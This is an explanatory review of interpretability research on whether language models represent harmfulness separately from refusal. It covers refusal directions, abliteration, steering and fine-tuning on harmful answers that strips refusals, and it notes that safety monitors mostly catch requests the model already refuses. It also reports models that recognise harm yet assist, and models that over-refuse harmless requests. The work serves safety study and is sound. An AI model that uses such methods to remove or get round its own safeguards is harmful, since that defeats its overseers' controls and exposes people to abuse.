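# Harm Recognition and Refusal in Language Models: Whether They Separate and How to Measure Both

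## What do harm recognition and refusal mean in a language model?

A language model is a computer program that predicts and writes text. Developers train it on very large collections of writing, then train it further to hold conversations, follow instructions, and decline instructions that would help a person do harm. Harm recognition is a model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, whatever it then does. Refusal is a response that declines to do what the user asked. Safety tests usually report a refusal rate, which is the share of a set of prompts (the texts that users send) that a model refuses, as decided by a stated classifier or judge. A model can recognise harm and help anyway. It can also refuse without recognising harm, so a high refusal rate on harmful prompts does not prove that the model recognises harm.

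### One request, four cases

Suppose a user asks a model to write an email impersonating a bank, so that an elderly customer will reply with her password. The model either recognises the harm or misses it, and it either refuses or writes the email.

| Case | What the user gets | What happened in the model | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises and refuses | No email | Judgement and response agree | None |
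| Recognises and answers | The email | The judgement exists but does not stop the answer | Tie the response to the judgement |
| Misses and refuses | No email | Something else triggers the refusal, perhaps the word "password" | Teach the distinction, so that the refusal no longer hangs on a word |
| Misses and answers | The email | The model treats the request as ordinary office work | Teach the distinction |

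The second and fourth cases can produce the same email word for word, so nobody can tell them apart by reading it. The third case passes a safety test as easily as the first, but a model that reacts to the word "password" will probably also refuse to help a customer who has forgotten hers.

This problem arises in languages with little text on the web, such as Swahili, Khmer and Yoruba. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) tested three open models on harmful and harmless prompts in 23 languages. The models refused an average of 87.9% of the harmful prompts in ten widely used languages, but only 43.9% in six low-resource languages. Refusals of harmless prompts stayed low throughout. These figures fit two explanations equally well. The models may fail to recognise that a request in Khmer is harmful, or they may recognise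 it and still not refuse. In the first case, they need to learn something new about harmful requests in Khmer. In the second, the developer has to make the response depend on recognition the models already have. *HARC* (2026) proposes a defence for the second case, which couples a model's internal signal for harmfulness to its signal for refusal.

The mix of the two failures also differs from model to model. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) examines dual-use prompts, which have both legitimate and harmful uses. When a model gave an unsafe answer, the researchers asked it whether the prompt called for an unrestricted answer, a constrained one or a refusal. They counted the choice of an unrestricted answer as a "detection failure" and any other choice as a "policy-execution failure". Both were common, and the balance between them did not appear to follow the overall rate of unsafe answers. Two models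 with the same rate may therefore need different fixes.

A developer who guesses why a model answers harmful requests can easily fix the wrong thing. One plausible guess is sycophancy, the tendency to please the user at the expense of independent judgement. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (Wang, Zou and Wu, 2026) tested whether reducing sycophancy increases refusal. In the largest of the three models tested, the method cut learned sycophancy by 62.0% relative to ordinary training on the same examples, but refusals of direct harmful requests rose by only 2.1% in relative terms. Some versions did recover refusals that the models had lost when users pressed them to comply. Wang, Zou and Wu caution that only a separate measurement of harm recognition could establish whether a model sees the harm and gives in to the user anyway.

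The same four cases exist for harmless requests, but refusing them is the mistake. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks how to kill the lights in a room. A model that refuses may have misread the request, or it may have read it correctly and refused because of the word "kill". Researchers call any refusal of a harmless request over-refusal.

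### How training produces refusals

After its first round of training, a language model continues text and does not consistently refuse requests. Developers teach it to refuse through fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs a request with the response the developer wants, so harmful requests are paired with refusals. Developers usually follow this with preference training, in which people or other models compare responses and the training makes the preferred kind more likely.

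Both methods reward the response without checking whether the model judged the request correctly. Han, Jeon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety for Whom?* that such training may align a model's behaviour without aligning its understanding. A model could learn what makes a request harmful or learn which words tend to come before a refusal, and on many training examples the two work equally well.

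The wording of the refusals in a model's training set also affects which harmless requests it later declines. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compares training responses that contain a refusal statement, a rationale for refusing, or both. Models trained on rationales alone answered more of the harmless prompts that look harmful. The different examples may also have changed how the models judge requests.

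Models sometimes refuse a request even when their response contains a good argument for helping. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, 2026) collected responses from 18 model configurations to requests for help evading rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed by an illegitimate authority, or that allowed a justified exception. The models refused 75.4% of these requests. In 57.5% of cases, they engaged with the reason the rule should not bind the user but still declined to help. Judging a rule is different from judging harm, so this is only indirect evidence, but it shows that a model can reach a relevant judgement that has little effect on its response.

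### Tokens, layers and directions

When a model answers a harmful request, researchers can examine the computation before the answer to learn whether the model recognised the harm. The model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and then processes them through a series of stages called layers. At each layer, every token has a long list of numbers called its internal state, or activation. This state also carries information about earlier tokens, so the state at the end of a request can reflect the whole request.

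A direction is a vector in the space of these internal states along which some property varies. Suppose that a state held only two numbers, so that each request was a point on a plane. Harmful requests cluster loosely around a mean of (6, 5), and harmless requests around a mean of (2, 2). Subtracting the second mean from the first gives (4, 3), an arrow that points from the harmless cluster to the harmful one. This is the difference-of-means direction. A new request's score is how far along the arrow its point lies. With the arrow scaled to length one, the harmless mean scores 2.8 and the harmful mean 7.8. A request at (5, 3) scores 5.8, slightly past the midpoint of 5.3. An activation probe is a simple classifier fitted to internal states, and the most basic kind calls a request harmful if this score passes a cut-off. In a real model the arrow has thousands of components, but the arithmetic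 is the same.

The method's weakness is that the arrow captures whatever differs, on average, between the two sets of requests. If a model refuses nearly all of the harmful requests and answers nearly all of the harmless ones, the arrow may reflect both the harmfulness of the request and the model's coming refusal.

The best-known use of such an arrow concerns refusal. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, also called weights). In each model they found one direction that controlled refusal. Erasing it from the model's internal states largely stopped the model from refusing a set of 100 harmful instructions, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. One model refused to list three benefits of yoga on the ground that yoga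 could be dangerous. Erasing the direction left scores on most general tests nearly unchanged but consistently lowered accuracy on a test of truthfulness. They described the work as an "existence proof" and warned that it might not carry over to larger or proprietary models.

Later studies have extended and complicated this finding. *Refusal Direction Is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* covers 14 languages and reports that a refusal direction taken from English also works in the others. Joad and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, found geometrically distinct directions for eleven categories of refusal and non-compliance, so a single direction does not fully account for refusal. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, studied models that write out a chain of reasoning before they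 answer. In these models, the reasoning text influences whether the model refuses, and erasing refusal directions works less reliably and does more damage to general ability.

Refusal removal means changing a model's weights or internal states so that it stops refusing, and "abliteration" is the common name for the form that erases a direction. The 2024 experiments measured what the models wrote after such a change, not whether they still recognised harm. The yoga answer could come from a model that had begun to judge yoga dangerous, or from one that was bound to refuse and produced a reason to fit the refusal.

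A direction's name does not establish whether it represents harm recognition or refusal. Aziz and colleagues call theirs a harmfulness direction, but they build it in essentially the same way as Arditi and colleagues, from the average difference between harmful and harmless prompts, and removing it also reduces refusal. Zhao and colleagues argue that models have separate directions for harmfulness and refusal.

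### Three ways to observe harm recognition

The simplest way is to ask the model. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) describes a test in two steps. The model first sees a request, predicts whether it would refuse it and rates its harm from 1 to 5. In a fresh context, with no memory of the first step, it then receives the same request as an ordinary user would send it. A question of this kind, which asks for a rating of harm on a numeric scale, is a harmfulness-rating probe. (Despite the similar name, it has nothing to do with an activation probe.)

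Han and colleagues used 2,902 harmful queries to test ten models that take in video from the user's point of view. Each model had to state what the user wanted to do, whether it could cause harm, who would be harmed, how, and with what consequence, not just give a number. A second model compared these replies with reference answers, and a reply counted as understanding only if it got both the intended action and enough of the harm right. The models often recognised a harm and assisted with it anyway.

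Asking a model whether a request is harmful cannot establish whether it made the same judgement while answering the original request, because the question itself draws attention to harm. A model that never considered harm while writing the bank email might still answer correctly when asked.

An activation probe avoids that difficulty because it reads the model's internal states while the model processes the request. Aziz and colleagues used one to score prompts in low-resource languages along a harmfulness direction taken from widely used languages. In most of the low-resource languages, a random harmful prompt scored higher than a random harmless one more than 85% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This held for several languages in which the models seldom refused, so information about harm was present. But harmful prompts scored lower than they did in the widely used languages,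 and fewer reached the range in which the models refuse. In the example on paper, the harmful cloud would slide back towards the halfway mark but stay ahead of the harmless one.

Based on this diagnosis, the researchers adjusted the cut-off using only 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each language, and strengthened or removed the direction accordingly while the model wrote. The gap between refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts rose to 54.5 percentage points, compared with 33.6 for the better of two existing methods. The model still answered some prompts with the direction added, so failure to act does not explain every case.

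A probe can pick up information that the model never uses, and it can pick up something other than what it was meant to measure. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) reports that internal readings of harm and of refusal were both lower for requests the model answered than for those it refused. In one group, 94% of the refused requests passed the threshold on the refusal reading, compared with 27% of the answered ones. A low harm reading on an answered request may mean that the model missed the harm, or that the probe was partly measuring refusal.

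The third way is to see whether the model acts on its judgement. A refusal alone is weak evidence of this, for the reasons already given, and an answer that warns the user and withholds the dangerous part may show more recognition than a stock apology. A better test is to change the internal signal and see whether the response changes. This is the most demanding of the three senses of recognition, and the one that matters to the person whose password is at stake.

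Studies that rely on different observations can reach opposite conclusions without contradicting each other. Suppose fine-tuning weakens the refusals of the model in the bank example. The model now writes the email and lowers its harm rating of the request from 9 out of 10 to 3, but an activation probe gives the same reading as before. A team using the ratings would report that recognition had fallen, while a team using the probe would report that it had survived. Both kinds of result have been published. Zhao and colleagues found internal readings of harm almost unchanged after fine-tuning on harmful examples, while in a different experiment an attack lowered a model's own harmfulness ratings.

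Most of this evidence comes from models under one of three kinds of pressure. Adversarial prompts reword a request or add text to it so that an unchanged model answers what it would normally refuse. Fine-tuning can create refusals, but it can also weaken them when the model is trained on harmful answers or even, as Wang and colleagues note from earlier work, on apparently benign examples. Direct edits change a model's weights or internal states without further training, as in the work of Arditi and colleagues. After fine-tuning or an edit, a researcher can give both versions of the model the same request and compare the results. An adversarial prompt, however, changes the text the model has to judge, so a lower harm reading may reflect the new wording rather than a loss of ability to recognize harm.

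## Does a model represent harmfulness separately from refusal?

Several open chat models represent harmfulness separately from refusal, although the evidence is better for some meanings of "separately" than for others. Because a model refuses most harmful requests and answers most harmless ones, researchers can distinguish the two properties only by using harmful requests that it answers and harmless requests that it refuses. Zhao and colleagues built their study around these exceptions.

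### Two places to read a request

The experiments used three chat models, Llama 2 Chat and Qwen2 Instruct (7 billion parameters each) and Llama 3 Instruct (8 billion). Chat software wraps the user's instruction in a template, a fixed set of special tokens that marks where the instruction ends and, in most models, where the reply should begin. The two natural places to look for a judgement of the whole request are the last token of the instruction and the last token of the template, which comes just before the model starts to write. Earlier work on refusal, including that of Arditi and colleagues, had concentrated on the last token of the template.

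The researchers compared the two positions because the models refused fewer harmful instructions from AdvBench, a standard test set, when the template tokens that follow the instruction were removed. The refusal rate, measured by searching the responses for stock phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", fell from 100% to 85.3% in Llama 2, from 98.0% to 81.3% in Qwen2 and from 96.0% to 58.9% in Llama 3. They inferred that a model may not form a refusal until it reaches the template. This is weak evidence on its own, since a model without its usual template is in a situation its training did not cover and could fail to refuse for other reasons, but it did suggest that the two positions might hold different information.

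### The exceptions change sides

To find out what each of the two positions holds, Zhao and colleagues averaged the model's internal states at that position over harmful instructions it had refused, and separately over harmless instructions it had answered. They did this at every layer, then measured how closely a new request's state resembled each average.

The measure of resemblance is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The cluster score is a simple difference:

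score = cos(state, refused-harmful centre) − cos(state, answered-harmless centre)

Suppose the state for "how do I kill the lights in my room?" has a cosine of 0.62 with the first centre and 0.70 with the second. Its score is 0.62 − 0.70 = −0.08, which puts it on the harmless side. A positive score would put it on the harmful side.

Harmful requests that the model answered and harmless requests that it refused show whether the score tracks harmfulness or refusal. An answered harmful request should score close to the refused harmful ones if the score tracks harmfulness, and close to the answered harmless ones if it tracks refusal. For a refused harmless request, the predictions are reversed. Llama 3, for instance, refused to explain the easiest way to "sever" one's employment with a company.

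In all three models, both kinds of exception grouped mainly by harmfulness at the last token of the instruction, but by the model's response at the last token of the template. The grouping by response appeared in early layers in Llama 3 and Qwen2, but only in later layers in Llama 2. The researchers also checked the neighbouring tokens, and in the middle layers only the last token of the instruction grouped both kinds of exception by harmfulness in every model.

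The harmful requests that the models answered were probably not all the same at both positions. Under normal conditions the models refused almost everything in the two main sets of harmful instructions, so the researchers needed a third set, Sorry-Bench, to find enough requests that the models answered. For the first position, they could also use requests that a model answered once the template tokens were removed. Part of the reversal could therefore come from differences between the requests.

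A second analysis avoids this problem by giving each request both scores, averaged over all layers. On Llama 2, the harmless requests that the model refused had clearly negative harmfulness scores. Many of the harmful requests that it answered still had positive scores. The model may have misjudged the others, so the answered group seems to contain both failures from the bank email example, which are answering a request despite recognising its harm and answering one after missing its harm.

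### From clusters to directions

The harmfulness direction is the difference-of-means arrow from the previous section, taken at the last token of the instruction:

harmfulness direction = mean state of harmful instructions − mean state of harmless instructions

The refusal direction comes from the same subtraction at the last token of the template, with refused and accepted instructions as the two groups. Each layer has its own harmfulness and refusal directions.

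Steering means adding such a direction to a model's internal states while it processes a request. Both directions made the models refuse harmless requests. In Llama 3, adding the harmfulness direction at layer 9 made the model refuse 94% of them, and adding the refusal direction at layer 11 made it refuse 100%. In Llama 2 and Qwen2, the harmfulness direction was much less effective than the refusal direction. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model's representation of harmfulness contributes to refusal but is sometimes not enough to cause it alone.

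The harmfulness and refusal directions are quite different. On Llama 2, their average cosine similarity was about 0.1, an angle of roughly 84 degrees. For comparison, the average cosine similarity with the refusal direction was 0.57 for new requests that the model refused and −0.14 for those it accepted.

However, the two arrows come from largely the same requests. In both cases, the harmful group consists mainly of harmful instructions that the model refused, but the researchers read the state at a different token for each arrow. The low cosine therefore shows that the difference between the groups changes from the end of the instruction to the end of the template, but not that one arrow represents harmfulness and the other refusal. The reversal gives those names some support, but it is also a correlation.

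### The reply inversion task

Steering on ordinary requests also can't show whether harmfulness and refusal are represented separately. A refusal, as with the yoga answer, could occur because steering changed the model's judgement of harm or because it triggered refusal directly. Zhao and colleagues needed a situation in which these two effects would produce opposite replies.

To solve this, they placed the instruction after the words "User wants to" and added the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" The model had to reply "Certainly" if the prompt could cause harm and "No" otherwise. It therefore had to report harm with the kind of word that begins a helpful answer, and report no harm with the kind that begins a refusal.

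Without any intervention, the model answers the question about the lights by explaining how to switch them off, and it replies "No" when asked about harm. If the researchers add the harmfulness direction, the model becomes more likely to refuse this ordinary request, and it starts to reply "Certainly" when asked about harm, as it would for a dangerous request. If they add the refusal direction, the model also refuses the request, but it generally still replies "No" when asked about harm.

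| Intervention | Ordinary request about the lights | "Could this user prompt cause harm?" |
|---|---|---|
| None | Answers | "No" |
| Add harmfulness direction | More likely to refuse | Shifts towards "Certainly" |
| Add refusal direction | Refuses | Mostly stays at "No" |

The main evidence is the harmfulness row, where a change in the model's judgement of harm explains both results. An arrow that only made the model decline would have kept the reply at "No", and one that only made it agreeable would not have made it refuse ordinary requests. The task provides causal evidence because the researchers changed the internal state and then observed the reply, rather than only noting that certain states and replies tend to occur together.

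The pattern also held for harmful requests, where the correct reply is "Certainly". Subtracting the harmfulness direction moved the model's reply to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not. The main results come from Qwen2, and the researchers found similar results with other questions and on Llama 3.

The results for the refusal direction are harder to interpret. Adding this direction pushes the reply towards "No". If it also slightly raised the model's estimate of harm, that would push the reply towards "Certainly", and the stronger effect would hide the weaker one. Subtracting the direction from a harmful request has the same problem, because doing so favours "Certainly", which is already the correct reply. The task is therefore good evidence that the harmfulness direction carries something other than refusal, but weaker evidence that the refusal direction carries no information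 about harm. Zhao and colleagues conclude only that steering along the refusal direction does not always change the model's judgement of harm.

The researchers also applied the two interventions to different tokens. They added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question, but the refusal direction had almost no effect there, so they added it to every token, including the template. In a further experiment, they removed this difference by taking directions from a series of tokens, running from just before the end of the instruction to the end of the template, and adding each one separately to the same tokens before the question. In Qwen2 and Llama 3, the direction from the last token of the instruction flipped the most replies from "No" to "Certainly".

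The wording of the question about harm remains a weakness. Small models sometimes ignored the question and answered the original instruction, so the researchers adapted it to each model. They found a wording for each model that separated the two directions, which is weaker evidence than showing that any reasonable wording would do so. They describe the study as an existence proof and warn that larger models may behave differently.

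### The same test on newer models

More recent work supports parts of this account and weakens others. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) examined four open models. OLMo-3, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 each have 7 or 8 billion parameters, while GPT-OSS has 20 billion and writes out its reasoning before it answers.

On GPT-OSS, harmful and harmless requests were about five standard deviations apart along the harmfulness direction at the instruction token, so the two groups barely overlapped. The cosine between this direction and a refusal direction from a later token was 0.16, close to the value for Llama 2. But when Reblitz-Richardson took both directions at the instruction token, the cosine was 0.977, an angle of 12 degrees, because the two contrasts overlap so heavily there that they give almost the same direction. In the middle of the model's reasoning,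 the cosine was 0.49. A cosine between the two directions therefore means little unless the researcher also states which token each came from.

Reblitz-Richardson also repeated the reply inversion test on Llama 3.1 and a larger, 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Adding the harmfulness direction flipped 33% of the replies in the Qwen model and 23% in Llama, but the Llama result failed a stricter check.

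Any large enough vector can disturb a model's computation, so a flipped reply does not prove that the vector's meaning caused the flip. Researchers therefore compare the direction with random vectors of the same length. If the random vectors flip as many replies, the direction has no special role. In this comparison, the harmfulness direction flipped none of Llama's replies and moved them towards "safe", the opposite of what the account predicts. The causal claim now depends on the Qwen model, where one-third of the replies flipped, and Reblitz-Richardson mentions no equivalent control for that result.

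The failure matters because Llama 3.1 is closely related to Llama 3, the model on which Zhao and colleagues reported success. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that a direction can separate two groups very well and still push a model's behaviour the opposite way when researchers add it. This is one possible explanation for the failure. If it is correct, Llama 3.1 could still represent harm clearly, but the direction that detects this representation would be the wrong one for changing it. Nobody appears to have tested this explanation on the Llama result. Differences in the wording of the question or the strength of the intervention could also explain the failure.

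### What refusal draws on

Experiments on the four-model panel also test how harm recognition and refusal are connected. Suppose a researcher runs two closely matched requests through a model, one for help embezzling from an employer and the other for help managing the employer's money honestly. The researcher copies part of the internal state from one run into the other and measures how far the model's internal refusal signal moves. If copying only the information about harm moves the signal as far as copying much more of the internal state does, refusal depends mainly on that information.

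In OLMo-3, Reblitz-Richardson copied increasing numbers of moral directions, meaning the directions along which the model's representations of morally loaded texts differ from those of neutral ones. Copying one direction produced 5% of a full copy's effect on the moral-judgement signal, and copying sixteen produced 66%. The effect on the refusal signal stopped rising at about 24%, while a single harm direction produced 33%. Roughly three-quarters of what drove refusal lay outside the sixteen moral directions. Refusal in this model seems to use a narrow signal about harm and leave much of the model's information about right and wrong unused.

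The comparison used only 42 pairs, and the confidence interval for the difference between the two signals included zero. Reblitz-Richardson estimated that resolving the difference would take about 140 pairs, and relied instead on the refusal curve levelling off in a similar place when new pairs were added to the old ones. The other models gave different results.

| Model | What refusal appears to draw on | Basis |
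|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B | Mainly harm | Copying states between paired requests |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Broad moral content | Copying states between paired requests |
| Qwen2.5 7B | More than a single harm direction; otherwise unresolved | Copying states, 19 pairs |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Mainly harm | Cosines between directions, with no copying test |

On Llama 3.1, copying moral content moved the refusal signal by 85% of the full effect and the judgement signal by 79%, so the effects were similar. The steering result also failed on this model. Harm, moral judgement and refusal may be more entangled in it than in other models.

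Reblitz-Richardson used published versions of OLMo-3 from different stages of training to look at when each representation forms. The moral directions had almost reached their final form by the end of the first round of training, before the model was trained to refuse. Later fine-tuning rotated them by about 40 degrees, after which they stayed stable. The model from the end of the first round had only a faint precursor of the refusal direction, with a cosine of 0.155 to its final form. Moral content is broader than harmfulness, so these results don't show exactly when harm recognition forms, but they fit the idea that fine-tuning adds refusal to a model that can already make many of the relevant distinctions.

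### Harm in the middle layers, refusal at the end

In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) studied Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model for English and the major Indian languages. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many specialised subnetworks, or experts. Like the models in the study by Aziz and colleagues, it refuses harmful requests less reliably in lower-resource languages than in English.

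The researchers used 100 harmful requests, each paired with a similarly worded harmless one, in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. They took a harmfulness direction from the request and a refusal direction from the point at which the model gives its verdict. In the middle of the network, the harmfulness directions were very similar across languages, with a cosine similarity of about 0.90 between English and the Indian languages. So the model represents harm in much the same way in all six languages, although the signal is stronger in English.

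The model has 19 layers, numbered 0 to 18. The requests it refused and those it answered were furthest apart along the harmfulness direction at layer 9, where the gap was still less than one standard deviation. The internal change that accompanied a refusal was almost perpendicular to the harmfulness direction in every layer, with a cosine of at most 0.10. This change was small in the early layers and largest in the last, at about six times its size at layer 11. Some of that growth is unrelated to refusal, because this model's internal states are unusually large in the last layer. The low cosines also compare directions from different positions, as in Llama 2 and GPT-OSS.

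The steering experiments do not depend on those angles. Kompella and Mahajan first added the harmfulness direction at layer 10 during a single forward pass. This made refusal more likely at that layer, but the effect faded within a few layers and was gone by the output. When they instead added the direction each time the model generated a token, the model refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered and only 4% of the harmless ones. A random direction of the same size changed about 13%. In this model, then, the harmfulness direction passes the kind of control it failed in Llama 3.1, although the experiment measured refusal, not judgements about harm.

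The effect also depended on the layer. The direction recovered refusals in 80% to 93% of cases between layers 5 and 10, but in only 47% at layer 12 and 29% at layer 14, by which point the model seems to have largely determined whether it will refuse. These results suggest that the model detects harm around the middle of the network, determines whether to refuse soon afterwards, and produces the refusal in the last layers as it writes. They may also explain the gap between languages. The experts most closely associated with harm overlapped considerably between English and the Indian languages at layer 11, but no more than chance by layer 18, so a shared signal about harm is processed by different experts in each language before the model responds.

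The researchers repeated part of the analysis on Qwen3-30B, another mixture-of-experts model, and again found that a late layer contributes most of the push towards refusal. That model does not write out its reasoning, so they could not use it to test the claim that refusal develops over many generated tokens. They regard the right angle between the harm and refusal directions as specific to the model and recommend measuring the angle in each model.

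### What "separate" can mean

Representations of two properties can be separate in direction, token position, layer or causal role, and showing one kind of separation does not establish the others.

The evidence that models represent harmfulness and refusal as different directions is largely the low cosine between them, which is easy to misread. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are nearly always close to perpendicular, so a cosine near zero is unremarkable. In some models, however, one dimension accounts for much of the variation in internal states: 59% in Qwen2.5 and 32% in Llama 3.1, according to Reblitz-Richardson (2026), *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*. Random directions that follow this pattern of variation can point almost the same way. A raw cosine therefore needs to be compared with those between random directions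 from the same model at the same position, and many published figures lack this comparison. Reblitz-Richardson's paper belongs to a research programme that outside groups have yet to replicate.

Better evidence that harmfulness and refusal have different directions is that the two vary differently across categories of harm. Zhao and colleagues calculated a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction for each category. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine of 0.6 with those for other categories, compared with 0.89 for the refusal direction. In the reply inversion task, subtracting this category's own harmfulness direction made the model reply "No" to all the harmful requests in the category, while subtracting the one for political campaigning did so for only 32% of them. The model's representation of harm thus depends on the kind of harm,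 while its representation of refusal is much the same throughout. A single harmfulness direction is therefore an average over rather different directions.

The reversal in three small models directly supports separation by position, but one later result seems to conflict with it. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports that refused harmless requests overlapped with answered requests along a general refusal direction. On Zhao and colleagues' account, the refused harmless requests should have grouped with the refused harmful ones at the end of the template. The two studies used different models and prompts, which may explain the disagreement. It could also mean that models refuse harmless requests through a somewhat different mechanism.

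Evidence for separation by layer is growing, but the details vary. The sequence in Sarvam-30B is the clearest example. *HARC* reports that the cosine between the two directions varies by layer in Llama 3.1, so they can be close together in one part of a network and far apart in another. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) also distinguishes each layer's attention module, which moves information between tokens, from its multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's state by itself. In six Qwen models that reason before answering, a probe could detect harmfulness throughout the reasoning, but the MLPs contributed strongly to refusal only at the start of the answer. This order matches the sequence in Sarvam-30B, though it involves position in the generated text as well as depth in the network.

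Separate causal roles are the hardest kind of separation to establish and the most important for anyone who wants to change one ability without damaging the other. Results from the reply inversion task support separate roles in the Qwen models and, less securely, in Llama 3. Harmfulness and refusal can have separate roles and still be connected. Adding the harmfulness direction produces refusals in Llama 3 and Sarvam-30B, so a model's representation of harm affects whether it refuses.

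It is less clear whether refusal influences moral judgement. In one experiment on OLMo-3, Reblitz-Richardson erased the refusal direction at a single layer. This changed the outcome for 50 of 100 harmful requests, but 33 of those changes were, unexpectedly, from an answer to a refusal. Accuracy on a test of moral judgement barely moved, from 74.2% to 75.0%. Erasing the direction for moral judgement instead turned 12 answers into refusals and no refusals into answers, which remains unexplained. Erasing random directions changed nothing. Llama 3.1 again behaved differently. When Reblitz-Richardson weakened its refusals with a related edit, its moral judgement also became less accurate.

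## Does harm recognition survive when refusal is removed?

Removing refusal from a model usually leaves information about harm in its internal states, but the model may become less accurate when asked which requests are harmful. In the bank email example, an edited model that now writes the email probably still has an internal state that marks the request as harmful. Whether it would label the request harmful if asked depends on the model and the edit. Most of the experiments measure internal states, so the evidence that the information survives is much stronger than the evidence that the model can still use or report it.

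### The same models with and without refusal

*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) has the widest comparison, covering twelve models with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters from four families. Each family includes a base model (pretrained only), an instruction-tuned model, and an abliterated version of the instruction-tuned model. Outside developers made the abliterated versions using the method of Arditi and colleagues.

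In each of the twelve models, Llorente-Saguer fitted a direction to 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, then used it to score about 1,400 others, including 250 harmless requests that sound dangerous. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect separation. It averaged 0.982 across the models, and the lowest was 0.970.

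A high AUROC can result from trivial differences in formatting. Every harmful request used for fitting ended in a full stop, and almost none of the harmless ones did, so a classifier that checked only the final punctuation mark would have scored above 0.99. Llorente-Saguer stripped the punctuation before measuring anything. The direction also separated harmful from harmless requests in datasets not used for fitting, with average AUROCs between 0.961 and 0.979, which makes it less likely that another formatting difference explains the result.

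The table compares the instruction-tuned models with their abliterated versions. Its last two columns give the share of harmful requests that the direction flags at a cut-off that flags only 1% of harmless ones.

| Family | AUROC, instruction-tuned | AUROC, abliterated | Caught at 1% false alarms, instruction-tuned | Caught at 1% false alarms, abliterated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.988 | 0.981 | 83.4% | 71.8% |
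| Qwen3.5 | 0.979 | 0.974 | 79.4% | 75.4% |
| Llama 3.2 | 0.988 | 0.991 | 85.7% | 89.4% |
| Gemma 3 | 0.981 | 0.980 | 76.6% | 74.2% |

Llorente-Saguer states that the abliterated models match their counterparts to within 0.003. That holds for Llama and Gemma, but the gaps in the two Qwen families are 0.007 and 0.005. These gaps are still very small, and they support the main conclusion that harmful and harmless requests are about as easy to tell apart from a model's internal states after abliteration as before.

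The last two columns are less reassuring. Across all twelve models, the direction caught an average of 79.7% of harmful requests at the strict cut-off. If a service received 10,000 harmless requests and 100 harmful ones, the direction would raise 100 false alarms and miss about 20 of the harmful requests, even though its AUROC is close to perfect. Abliteration also seems to weaken detection in Qwen2.5 more by this measure than by AUROC, since the share of harmful requests caught falls by almost 12 percentage points, but the confidence intervals for the two shares overlap widely, so the fall may be noise.

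The base models did nearly as well as the others, with AUROCs from 0.970 to 0.987. Their internal states separated the two kinds of request before fine-tuning had taught them to refuse consistently. This agrees with the finding that moral directions in OLMo-3 form during the first round of training. It also helps explain why abliteration does so little damage to the signal, which was there before the refusal behaviour that abliteration removes.

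### The result depends on where the researcher looks

Llorente-Saguer obtained these figures by taking the highest value of each component of the internal state across all the tokens of a request. Arditi and colleagues used the last token of the chat template instead. In the four instruction-tuned models, the directions from these two methods were about 73 degrees apart, although each separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly.

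The difference matters because abliteration erases a direction of the kind found at the end of the template. Llorente-Saguer erased that direction from recorded internal states and fitted new probes to what was left. For probes that used the whole request, AUROC changed by no more than 0.02. For probes at the last token of the template, it fell from about 0.99 to between 0.60 and 0.81. A team that probed only the end of the template could therefore conclude that the edit had destroyed much of the model's harm recognition, even though probes across the whole request would show almost no loss.

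Editing a model's weights differs slightly from erasing a direction from recorded states, because the later layers of an edited model respond to the change. The tests on abliterated models used only the method that covers the whole request, so they do not show what remains at the last token of the template, where earlier experiments found the strongest link to refusal.

The results also depend on which model the direction is fitted to. In Gemma 3, the direction fitted to the base model lay 73 degrees from the one fitted to the instruction-tuned model (the match with the other angle is a coincidence). When Llorente-Saguer applied the base model's direction to the instruction-tuned model, the AUROC was 0.922, compared with 0.979 for the instruction-tuned model's own direction, and the share of harmful requests caught at the strict cut-off fell from 75.1% to 17.5%. Fine-tuning had moved the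 signal, so testing with only the base model's direction would make it look as though the model had lost its ability to recognize harm.

Abliteration moved the harm direction much less. In every family, directions fitted to the instruction-tuned models lost at most 0.003 in AUROC when applied to the abliterated versions. Even so, a researcher who finds a lower score after an edit should fit a new direction to the edited model before concluding that the information has disappeared.

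### Fine-tuning on harmful answers

Fine-tuning changes a model more broadly than erasing one direction does, so it is a harder test of whether the harmfulness signal survives. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on between 50 and 400 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The models began to answer harmful requests that were not in the training set, but the harmfulness scores at the last token of the instruction barely changed, regardless of the number of training examples.

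The internal refusal scores also changed little, which is odd because the models had stopped refusing. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this kind of fine-tuning mainly affects the style of the response, not how the model interprets the request. The scores may also be too coarse to show the change, since each is averaged over all layers. If refusal scores can stay stable while refusals disappear, a stable harmfulness score is weaker evidence that recognition survived. Zhao and colleagues claim robustness only for the "tested narrow finetuning attack".

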